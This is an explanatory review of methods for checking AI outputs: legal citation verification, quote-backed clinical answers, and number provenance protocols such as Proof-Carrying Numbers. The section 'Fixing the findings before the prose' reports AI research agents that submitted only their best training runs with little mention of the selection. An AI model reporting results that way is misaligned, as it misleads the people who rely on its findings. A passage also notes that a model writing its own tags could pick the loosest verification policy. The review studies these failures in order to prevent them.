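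| The case did not hold what the filing says | Reading the opinion | 83% | 66% |
| A later court has overruled the case | A citator (a service that tracks how later courts treated a case), then reading | Not tested | Not tested |

The citations in the first row, where the score is perfect, are easy to catch because the researchers made them with reporters that don't exist. Step 2 of Free Law Project's lookup would reject them without any model. Only 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with 76% for Opus 4.8. Both figures would be lower in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

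Checking a pincite requires no legal skill, only a text that shows where each printed page begins. But for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers, and a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page markers.

The models also differed in how they treated a missing record. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 elsewhere, sometimes by finding another court document that cited the same case.

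That workaround is becoming less safe, because judges now name fake cases when they punish people for citing them. Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the fake opinion's text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days. By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspected fabrications. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at the same citation. A checker that accepts any court's mention of a case as proof that the case exists would have to exclude decisions that discuss suspected fabrications.

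### Where legal judgment starts

In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content of a defamatory statement. The case exists, and the name and citation match, but according to Liu and colleagues, the opinion doesn't address that point.

An exact quotation doesn't prove that the case supports the filing either. The words may come from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument that it later rejects. Code can separate the dissent from the majority opinion if the database labels them. But only the part of an opinion that the decision rests on binds later courts, and lawyers often disagree about which part that is. The planted misstatements were easier to judge. When a senior expert reviewed 40 of them, the two reviewers agreed on 95%.

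Checking whether a cited case has been overruled is partly lookup and partly judgment. The established citators, Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, require subscriptions. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that Free Law Project is building a free one, but it isn't ready. The software company Filevine, which sells a rival citator, told Legal Tech Monitor (2026) that the established ones make mistakes.

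Even a correct warning needs interpretation. One brief in the Princeton collection cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* and adds that the court later vacated the judgment "on other grounds". A citator can show that the judgment was vacated, but someone still has to determine whether the court's reasoning on the cited point survived. Giving a model more to read doesn't necessarily help. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested models on 6,294 legal claims, some of which rested on overruled decisions. The models did worse with unrestricted web search than from memory, because the search brought up precedents without authority.

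### How often AI tools still get cases wrong

Companies that sell legal research software reduce invented cases by having the system find real decisions first and then write an answer from them. Stanford HAI points out that either step can introduce errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025, first released in 2024) tested three such products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include real cases cited for claims they don't support.

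Those products have changed since, and the newer evidence on legal products consists mostly of incidents. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled in a case where a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Vaquill found 117 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and name a tool. About 57 of them name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. These counts can't show which tool is more reliable, because the number of lawyers using each one is unknown. Hicks cites newer research by the legal AI company Harvey, in which the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. In part of that test the models searched CourtListener, so the cases were real.

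Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, which are general chatbots, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. One plausible reason for the rise is that the newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so current models may do better.

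### What courts require of filers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, whichever tool they used. Some courts have added explicit rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification duty on one firm after sanctioning its lawyers. It also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the source of the error.

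In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had corrected nothing when they deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited for. The $110,204 financial penalty is the largest against American lawyers in Charlotin's database.

A federal court in Ohio went further in 2024 and warned a lawyer that it would disregard any case citation without a pincite, the page number of the cited passage. This fail-closed rule makes the writer supply the location of the evidence. It is harder on people without a lawyer, who often lack access to Westlaw or Lexis and so may be unable to find the page number. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers all the country's courts, so an Ontario tribunal could fairly say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

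## Clinical answers backed by verbatim quotes

A doctor who asks an AI system for a cholesterol target may get an answer with a working link to a guideline of more than a hundred pages. The doctor still has to find the sentence that supports the answer, and the guideline may not contain one. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

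A verbatim quote shortens that search, because the doctor can compare its words with the answer without opening anything else.

### Three ways to get the words right

The simplest way to back an answer with verbatim quotes is to let the model type the quote and have a program search for it in the source. An exact search rejects many quotes that any reader would accept, because the source has a line break or a footnote number in the middle of the sentence. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study of clinical answers, therefore normalizes both texts before comparing them. Its program puts everything in lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, collapses repeated spaces into one, and strips reference numbers, bullets and table markup. It also accepts a quote with an ellipsis if the quote has at least two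 pieces of ten or more characters and those pieces occur in the source in the same order. It ignores shorter pieces.

These allowances can let errors through. In an invented example, a guideline says, "Aspirin is recommended for adults with a prior stroke. It is not recommended for adults over 70 without cardiovascular disease." The quote "Aspirin is recommended ... for adults over 70 without cardiovascular disease" passes the ellipsis rule but reverses the advice. Normalization is safer, but a program that also dropped punctuation would treat 1.5 mg and 15 mg as the same dose. How much the allowances matter depends on the model. Exact comparison accepted 99.5% of the quotes from Claude Opus 5 but only 44.8% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With normalization, another 23.9% of Haiku's passed.

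Copying errors disappear if the model never types the quote. Software numbers the sentences of the source, the model writes only a number or a range, and the software copies those sentences into the answer. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a commercial version for developers who use Claude. The service splits a document into sentences, Claude writes its citations in an internal format, and software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location (a pair of character positions in a plain text file or a page range in a PDF). An earlier version of the page described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers".

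That guarantee covers the accuracy of each quote, but it doesn't ensure that every claim has one. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation, because the service doesn't promise one. A prompt that asks for only structured data may produce few citations or none. The model can also cite the wrong passage. Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting*, an earlier healthcare design that shows looked-up passages on a blue background, carries the same warning.

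Models that write pointers tend to select too much text. In *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), models answered questions about long documents and cited numbered sentences. GPT-4o's average citation covered about six sentences, and its answers scored 88% as high for correctness as when it answered without citations. A small model the researchers trained for the task cited much shorter passages, and its answers improved slightly when it cited.

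*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to quote British hospital guidelines, by choosing line numbers or by copying sentences out. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 96 questions about acute care. Its answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers when it chose line numbers, and 83% when it copied. But the line-number answers were more than twice as long, and only 54% of their words appeared in the reference answers, compared with 79% for the copied answers. Three clinicians from the research team rated 62.5% of the line-number answers as just right. They found no major omissions but too much material in 29%, which is usually a smaller problem for a doctor than missing material.

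The comparison somewhat favours line numbers, because the reference answers for this hospital were selections of guideline lines. The line-number method also did worse on longer documents. On national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's line-number answers averaged 441 words, compared with 69 for its copied answers. A model can select a long passage by writing only a short range of line numbers, which may explain the extra length.

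Software can also restrict what a model can write. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software can set the probability of any forbidden token to zero. GopherCite, the model in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), could continue a quote only with words that came next in a source document. The same technique can enforce a closed list of sources, like the one in *Paper Pilot*, by permitting only valid source numbers. *Guarantees*, the documentation of the citeformer software library, describes a test in which the prompt required citations to sources 7 and 8 when only six sources existed. The unrestricted model cited them, but the restricted model could not. One of the library's settings cuts sentences off at 240 characters, even mid-clause, so that small models reach the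 citation.

A model restricted to source text can still begin or end a quote in the wrong place. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open models to reproduce requested passages from biomedical articles. The models got between 41% and 77% exactly right. Their errors included changing a word or character, stopping too early and running past the end. Allowing only source text raised the average from 62.3% to 62.5%. On contracts, the restricted models got none right, because the clauses had to go inside JSON, a data format with its own rules for quotation marks and line breaks. A trained add-on that controls when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop raised the average on biomedical articles to 86.4%. This test is stricter than a check for verbatim wording, because a verbatim quote that starts one sentence early counts as wrong.

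*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that restricted generation always gives verbatim text, but that an answer is lost if the model breaks the required structure. Without the restriction, models often wrote snippets that differed from the source by a few tokens.

| Method | What the model writes | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
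| Matching afterwards | The full quote | A quote that passes occurs in the source, apart from the allowed differences | A slip in copying leaves the claim without evidence |
| Pointer | A sentence number or range | The displayed words come straight from the stored source | The model points to the wrong sentences, too many, or none |
| Restricted generation | The full quote, from permitted tokens only | The words occur in a row in the source | The quote starts or stops in the wrong place, or the format breaks |

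All three establish fidelity only, and for a doctor the question is whether the quote backs the whole answer.

### Fourteen models and 222 questions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the first method, matching, to test how well current models would do with a prompt alone. Their sources were three American Heart Association guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol and preventing cardiovascular disease, and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the options with a patient.

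For each question, DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the relevant guideline sections once, and all fourteen models answered from those sections, so the results don't depend on how well each model searches. The researchers prompted the models to write two or three short sentences and to follow each clinical claim with a marker naming the section and containing a short verbatim quote. They then put each answer through four steps.

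1. Code removes the markers and splits the answer into sentences. A model judge keeps the sentences that state at least one clinical claim.
2. Code tests whether each of these sentences has a citation. A marker counts only for the nearest claim sentence before it.
3. Code searches for the quote in the named section, with the allowances for formatting and ellipses.
4. A model judge reads the question, the sentence and the quotes that passed. It decides whether the quotes support every point in the sentence, some points or none, or contradict it.

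A sentence can contain several claims, and it passes the last step only if the quotes support all of them. The table gives results for eight of the models, as shares of each model's claim sentences.

| Model | Claim sentences | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | Fully supported by its quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
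| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quote to at least 90% of their claim sentences without special software to force them. The other three were all small models, and they fell short partly because of how they formatted citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted for only one sentence. If each marker could count for up to five sentences, its citation coverage would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%. Haiku 4.5 often put the guideline's words directly into its answer. After code removed the markers, many of its sentences no longer stated a claim,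 so only 345 of 792 remained.

### Why Claude Opus 5 fell from 98.0% to 37.1%

All of Opus 5's quotes passed the string comparison, and 645 of its 658 claim sentences had at least one such quote. The judge found that the quotes fully supported 244 of those 645 sentences, partly supported 399 and did not support 2. GPT-5.4 had 527 sentences with a verbatim quote, and the judge found 405 fully supported and 122 partly supported. So Opus 5 almost always quoted something relevant, but most of its sentences contained a detail missing from the quotes.

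In one answer, Opus 5 recommended counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from week 12 to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The supporting quote included the dose and purpose but not the starting week. A doctor could confirm most of the sentence from the quote, but would have to open the guideline to check when treatment should begin.

The researchers call this an unsupported addition, and they define three other ways a sentence can go beyond its quote. Across all fourteen models, the judge found 3,145 sentences that their quotes supported only partly or not at all.

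| Failure | What happens | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The sentence adds a point that the quote doesn't contain | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strength inflation | "Is reasonable" in the quote becomes "should" in the answer | 293 | 9% |
| Scope inflation | Advice for one group of patients becomes advice for everyone | 115 | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

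An unsupported addition may well be true, and the guideline may state it a few lines later. The other three are rarer but worse, because the answer overstates what is in the quote. Opus 5 had 40 cases of strength inflation, the most of any model, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4.

Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 at every sentence length. It also writes longer sentences, which have more details to support. Half of its quoted sentences had at least 35 words.

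| Words in the sentence | Share of Opus 5's sentences | Fully supported, Opus 5 | Share of GPT-5.4's sentences | Fully supported, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 17% | 59.3% | 37% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 | 31% | 42.6% | 34% | 76.4% |
| 35 or more | 52% | 28.1% | 29% | 72.1% |

These figures suggest that sentence length accounts for roughly 7 points of the 39-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Opus 5 had full support for 37.8% of its quoted sentences, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written short and long sentences in the same proportions as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its figure would have been about 45%.

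Opus 5 quoted slightly more text per sentence than GPT-5.4. It attached an average of 1.62 quotes to each sentence, at 176 characters each, while GPT-5.4 attached 1.74 quotes at 150 characters each. The remaining explanation is that GPT-5.4 was better at picking quotes that covered what it had written, or at writing only what its quotes covered. The study can't distinguish between the two.

### Finding the missing evidence

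To test whether the unsupported details were invented, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported sentence that contained an unsupported addition, along with all the guideline sections that the answering model had read. They asked it to copy out passages that supported the whole sentence, then used code to check that the passages were verbatim. This produced full support for 316 of 345 such sentences from Opus 5, which raised its share of fully supported sentences from 37.1% (244 of 658) to 85.1% (560 of 658). GPT-5.4's share rose from 75.6% to 92.7%, so most of the gap between the two models disappeared.

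Opus 5 had apparently taken most of the details from the guideline but failed to quote the lines they came from. That is much less serious than making them up, and a second pass over the answer could repair many cases before a doctor sees it. The 85.1% is probably somewhat too high, because code checked only the wording of the recovered passages, and the claim that they support the whole sentence rests on DeepSeek's own judgment. Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6% because so many of its sentences had no valid quote to begin with.

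Part of the problem was that the prompt asked for a short passage. The researchers reran all the models with one instruction changed to require that the quote support every point in the claim. Quotes became 27% longer on average, and the share of quoted sentences with full support rose for every model. As a share of all claim sentences, full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini reached 88.6%, the highest result in the study. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached fewer valid quotes.

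Some of Opus 5's improvement may be luck. When the researchers repeated the original test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the 37.1% in the main results was low by chance. Compared with the average of the three runs, the new instruction added about 13 points rather than 17. That is still a large gain for changing a few words, which makes it a good first step for anyone building such a system.

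### How far to trust the judge and the questions

Everything after the string comparison depends on a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the fourteen models under test. Two of the researchers labelled 70 sentence-quote pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%.

When the two annotators disagreed with the judge, they were usually more lenient. Both accepted all 30 pairs the judge had called fully supported, but of the 30 it had called partly supported, one annotator considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If the judge was too strict about 15% of the partial cases for every model, the true rate would be roughly 46% for Opus 5 and 79% for GPT-5.4. Thirty pairs are too few for a firm correction, but the gap between the models is far too large for the judge's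 strictness to explain.

Two other judges ranked the two models in the same order but did not agree on the exact level. Among sentences with a verbatim quote, GPT-5-mini rated 38.9% of Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, almost the same as DeepSeek. Grok 4.3 was stricter, at 29.6% and 64.1%. The choice of judge mattered more for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 73.5% with DeepSeek and 53.6% with Grok. A hospital that required 70% full support, for example, could pass or reject that model depending on the judge.

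The task was easier than real use because GPT-4o-mini wrote each question from a particular subsection, so the guidelines always contained an answer. Doctors also ask about things that no guideline covers, and a model should then say so. The study doesn't measure how often models would instead present a loosely related quote as an answer. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions. One approved all of them and the other approved 130, with edits to the remaining five, so the questions were at least reasonable.

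The source text can also contain errors, because the researchers replaced the guidelines' tables and figures with GPT-4o transcriptions. A quote from a dosing table passes if it matches the transcription, even if GPT-4o misread the dose. Any quote checker that works from a converted copy has this problem, and a pointer system would also reproduce the wrong dose.

Models also gave genuine but insufficient quotes in a much narrower task. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked them to label whether each trial admitted patients with localized or metastatic disease, and to back the label with an exact quote. Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs produced a quote that occurred in the abstract. A model judge found that the quote supported the label in only 48.0% to 78.8% of the cases that had one.

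Requiring a quote also made the models decline more often, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes returned invalid output. The share of abstracts that Gemini labelled fell from 98.3% to 92.8%. But the labels with supporting quotes were more accurate than the full set. A system could therefore accept those labels automatically and send the rest to a person, though this would mean more manual work.

### Answers that lead with the quote

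Most of these systems have the model write an answer in its own words and attach quotes to it. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes that the AI instead look for a primary source and answer with an exact passage from it, long enough for the reader to judge its meaning. The screen would name the person who wrote the passage and let the reader expand it into the full document. A simple automatic check would confirm that the passage was copied correctly. The post's author wants every claim from an AI to come with a human who is responsible for it, partly because they worry that invented material will crowd original statements off the internet.

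The post includes a working version, which is a file of instructions for Claude. Under these instructions, Claude should write a summary line of under 100 characters, then quote the source, usually for two to six sentences with the key ones in bold, and then give a dated link to it. If Claude can't find an original source, it should say so. The format leaves little room for unsupported additions because the model writes only one short line of its own, though that line can still overstate the passage below it.

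A commenter objected that this works only if someone has already written down the fact, at a level the reader can follow. A quote can't explain something in a new way, combine several sources or reason about a new case. The author agreed and added that these are most of what people want from language models. For such requests, the system would retrieve the sources, have a model write an explanation from them, and then check each claim against the originals. It would label inferences and show the sources beside the text.

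The reply is reasonable, but it brings back the hard problem of deciding whether the quotes support an explanation the model has written. In the Johns Hopkins results, the quotes often fell short even for answers of two or three sentences. The recovery experiment is more encouraging, since a second search found passages for more than nine in ten of Opus 5's incomplete cases.

Inferences are harder to deal with. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug for diabetes and another advises against it in kidney disease. A model can quote both, but neither contains advice for a patient with both conditions. The quotes let a doctor check what the model started from, and the label marks the last step as the model's own. Another commenter, who finds that models' own summaries turn vague, suggested a partial workaround: asking for a summary made entirely of excerpts. Using only excerpts avoids paraphrase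 but can't supply an explanation that the source lacks.

Copyright may be a bigger practical obstacle than synthesis. One commenter believed that the companies behind the main chatbots had tuned them to quote very little, for fear of lawsuits, and that a quote-first format would therefore never become the default. Another reported that Claude's instructions on the claude.ai website, though not in the programming tool Claude Code, forbade quotes of more than 15 words. When asked about this, Claude also listed a limit of one quote per source. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the post's author said such limits would explain why the quoting instructions had taken so much trial and error.

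A 15-word limit would rule out most of the quotes discussed here. Opus 5's quotes averaged 176 characters, or nearly thirty words, and those in the forum proposal would be several sentences long. A limit of one quote per source would be just as restrictive, since an answer about high blood pressure may need three passages from the same guideline. The stricter prompt in the Johns Hopkins study worked partly by making quotes longer, so a tight word limit would also prevent the easiest known improvement.

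The limits seem to apply to particular products rather than to the technique. Anthropic's Citations service returns whole sentences from documents the customer supplies, so a hospital with the right to use a guideline could display full passages from its own copy. For open web pages, a system could show a few words and a link that opens the page at the right sentence, as the forum author's instructions already request where possible. A program can check those words and the link, but the reader has to open the page to see the rest. Paywalls remain a problem. The instructions tell Claude to avoid paywalled sources and suggest looking for papers on Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive, but a hospital could hardly build a clinical tool on sites that distribute papers without the publishers' permission.

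## Numbers and findings taken from a data record

Unlike a quoted sentence, a number from a well-kept database comes with labels for its country, quantity, year and unit, so a program could in principle check what the number refers to as well as its digits. Three designs use such records, and they differ in which decisions they leave to the language model.

| Decision | SymGen (2023) | Proof-Carrying Numbers (2025) | Claim-locked reporting (2026) |
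|---|---|---|---|
| Which findings to report | Model | Model | Software |
| Which record a number comes from | Model | Model | Software |
| The digits on the screen | Software | Model, then software checks them | Software |
| Whether to mark a number as verified | No marks | Software | No marks |
| How strongly to state a finding | Model | Model | Software sets a limit |
| The linking words | Model | Model | Model |

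### Field names instead of digits

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues gave a model a table of data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and asked for a summary with field names in place of the values. The model writes `{{visitor.city}}` instead of "Portland", for example. A parser then copies the value from that field into the text, so the model can't mistype a score. Readers can hover over a number to see which field it came from, which makes checking faster.

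If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the parser prints "undefined", which a reader will notice. This happened in at most 4% of the biographies and game summaries in the tests. But MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* points out that a reader gets no warning when the model names a real but incorrect field.

In summaries of 20 games, GPT-3.5 named the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. By comparison, a program that searched the finished text for each value in the table and linked it to that field was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in many places in a basketball table. Even at 99.5%, a summary with forty references would contain at least one wrong reference about one time in six.

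Writing in field names lowered the quality of the weaker model's answers. On 32 finance questions, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66%. GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%, a difference of two questions. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

The model still writes everything between the fields. It can insert both teams' scores correctly and then name the loser as the winner.

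### A tag, a record and four matching rules

In Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), the World Bank protocol that Solatorio published in September 2025, the model writes the digits itself, so PCN is less strict than SymGen in that respect. However, software compares each number with its record to determine whether to display it as verified.

A record has seven parts:

$$c=\langle \text{identifier},\ \text{indicator},\ \text{entity},\ \text{time},\ v^*,\ u,\ m\rangle$$

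Here $v^*$ is the official value, $u$ is its unit, and $m$ holds other details such as the version of the dataset. The model receives the records that a search has found and must wrap every number it uses in a tag with the record's identifier. The display software looks up that record, converts the typed number into the record's unit to get $\hat v$, and compares it with $v^*$. A policy determines which of four rules may count as a match:

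- **Exact:** $\hat v=v^*$.
- **Rounded to $d$ decimals:** $\mathrm{round}_d(\hat v)=\mathrm{round}_d(v^*)$.
- **Alias:** $\hat v\cdot s=v^*$ for some permitted scale $s$, so that "5.7 thousand" can match 5,700.
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** $|\hat v-v^*|\le\max(\delta,\rho|v^*|)$, where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ a proportional one. The text must also include a permitted word such as "about".

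Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, matching to one decimal place for economic growth, and matching within a tolerance for journalism. The data provider can publish the matching policy with the data. The protocol also lets a tag name its own policy, but that seems unwise unless the software restricts the choice, since the model writes the tags and could pick the loosest policy.

Solatorio demonstrates the protocol with a question about Philippine GDP growth in 2024. The search returns record 0328 from the World Bank's data, with the value 5.69201612823412. The model outputs 5.69% and tags the number correctly. The demonstration uses the exact rule, which requires all fourteen decimals, so the software attaches a warning even though the figure is correctly rounded. Under the rounding rule with one decimal, 5.69 passes, because both numbers round to 5.7.

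### What the guarantees promise

Solatorio proves that the protocol is sound and fail-closed. Soundness means that every number marked as verified matches a record under the policy. Fail-closed means that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, its tag names a nonexistent record, or the comparison fails. A number with no tag appears as ordinary text, while one that fails the comparison gets a warning.

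Each proof is a line or two long, because the software assigns the mark only after it finds a match. Soundness therefore guarantees only that a marked claim passed the matching rule. If the rule is loose, the marks are weak evidence for the claims, even though the system is sound.

A stricter policy can remove marks but never add them, so an application can offer strict and relaxed settings with predictable effects. A model can't verify its own number by typing a tick, because the software sets the status only from the comparison. A typed tick could still fool a reader unless the software deletes it, and Solatorio's sample code deletes earlier marks only inside the tags.

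### Errors that pass as verified

The rounding rule, as written, rounds both numbers before comparing them. Suppose the record lists the Philippine economy's growth as 5.7% and the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. If the model writes that the economy grew by 6.4%, the software marks the figure as verified, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. Any figure from 5.5 to just under 6.5 would pass.

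The remedy is to round only the record, to as many decimals as the reader sees:

$$\hat v=\mathrm{round}_k(v^*),\qquad k\ge d,$$

where $k$ is the number of decimals on the screen and $d$ is the smallest number the policy allows. With $d=0$, the figures 6 and 5.7 pass, while 6.4 and 6.0 fail. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, a test of AI agents that read company filings, compare digits in much this way, at the rounding the claim itself uses. Another option is to borrow from SymGen and have the software print the rounded number, so that the model never types it.

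The alias rule has a similar gap. It requires that some permitted scale make the numbers equal, but it doesn't require the sentence to name that scale, so the software could accept a bare "5.7" as a match for 5,700. The software could require the word "thousand" beside the number, just as the tolerance rule requires "about".

More seriously, all four rules compare only values. If the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024" and tags the number with the Philippine record, the number passes. It also passes if the sentence gives the wrong year or calls the figure inflation. Solatorio's sample code collects the country and date along with each value, but no rule uses them. Even the demonstration has a small error of this kind, where the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%" although nothing in the record marks the figure as a projection. A looser rounding policy would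 have marked that number as verified.

Errors like these matter because attaching a correct number to the wrong thing is the most common failure of current agents on company filings, according to Zhu and colleagues. There are at least three ways to reduce such errors in PCN.

The easiest fix is to print the record's labels next to the number, as in "5.7% (GDP growth, Philippines, 2024)". If the claim is about Vietnam, a reader would then see the mismatch immediately. PCN's interface already shows these details when readers hover over a verified number, but few people will hover over every one.

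Code could also compare the sentence with the record. Country names and years come from short lists, so a program can search for them and withhold the mark if the sentence names only a different country. It would need extra rules for sentences that compare two countries, and it couldn't interpret a phrase like "its neighbour". PCN's task is easier than that of the checker Alfaqeeh and colleagues built, because the tag already identifies which record to compare with the sentence.

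In the strictest option, software writes the country, indicator and year as well as the number, all from one record. This prevents a mismatch within the phrase, but it makes the prose stiffer, and the model can still add something false around the phrase.

PCN's record format has no separate field for scope and may need one too. Zhu and colleagues describe what a number refers to by entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Scope separates, for example, one firm's shareholding from that of its whole group.

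### No measurements yet

Solatorio's paper reports no systematic evaluation. It mentions early experiments in which models wrote the tags with "reasonable recall" but gives no figure. The omission is important because a number without a tag cannot receive a mark. If a model tagged only half its numbers, readers would probably start to ignore the marks.

The World Bank has since released the software, with a ready-made version for its Data360 service. Neither Solatorio's code repository nor the World Bank's project site includes test results. *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, a World Bank blog post by Solatorio, argues that average accuracy means little to a policymaker who needs to know whether one number is right. That is a good argument for marking individual numbers, but anyone deciding whether to install PCN still needs to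 know how many numbers get tags, how many correct ones get warnings, and how often a verified number appears in a false sentence.

The blog post also says the system treats a model's failure to follow the protocol as a detectable error. The system can detect a missing tag or a nonexistent record, but not a real record used in a sentence about the wrong country.

### Fixing the findings before the prose

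A report can mislead through its choice of numbers even when every number is correct and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study in which AI research agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the study's author removed selection that broke the rules. PCN would have verified the agents' best results because they were real.

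*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes claim-locked reporting, a method in which the model does not choose the findings. The method starts after an ordinary statistical program has finished the analysis.

1. A claim builder turns the results into a list of permitted claims, called a ledger. Each claim has its source, its numbers, its direction (an increase or a decrease, for example) and a limit on how strongly the report may word it. If a required field has no source, the builder doesn't create the claim.
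2. A risk auditor applies fixed rules to each claim and records known statistical hazards.
3. A policy controller acts on those warnings. It can weaken the permitted wording or ban the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording.
4. A renderer prints the numbers, tables and directions directly from the ledger.
5. The language model writes short linking passages, with the limits in its prompt.

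The main example is a brain-imaging study of obesity with 428 participants. The scans show how closely activity moves together in each pair of 246 brain regions, which gives 30,135 pairs. The researchers found differences between obese and normal-weight participants in 10,041 pairs, a third of the total. When they also adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 of these differences remained.

A model that saw both results could write that obesity alters 10,041 brain connections. The number would be right, but the sentence would leave out that nearly all the differences disappear after the adjustment. The ledger puts both results into one claim:

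| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The analyses before and after adjusting for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 pairs, 8 pairs, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | Absorbed after adjusting for BMI |
| Risk | The group label and BMI overlap |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "Independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The collapse is partly arithmetic, because BMI defines the two groups and adjusting for it removes most of what separates them, regardless of the biology. Fan and colleagues therefore present the case as a test of reporting and draw no conclusion about obesity from it.

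### Gains of 37.4 and 20.5 points

Fan and colleagues measured how consistent a report's numbers are when a model writes the report again from the same results. They divided the count of numbers found in both reports by the count found in either. If one report contains 10,041, 8 and 99.9 and another contains only the first two, they score 67%. Numbers within 5% of each other counted as the same, which favours methods whose numbers vary slightly between reports.

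The most informative comparison is with a template, where the model chooses which values to put in the slots and software prints them. On the brain-imaging reports, the template scored 61.1% and claim-locked reporting scored 98.5%. This gain of 37.4 points is clear, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 59.7). On short summaries of 200 clinical trials, the template scored 79.5% and claim-locked reporting scored 100%, a gain of 20.5 points with a narrower interval of 17.8 to 23.1.

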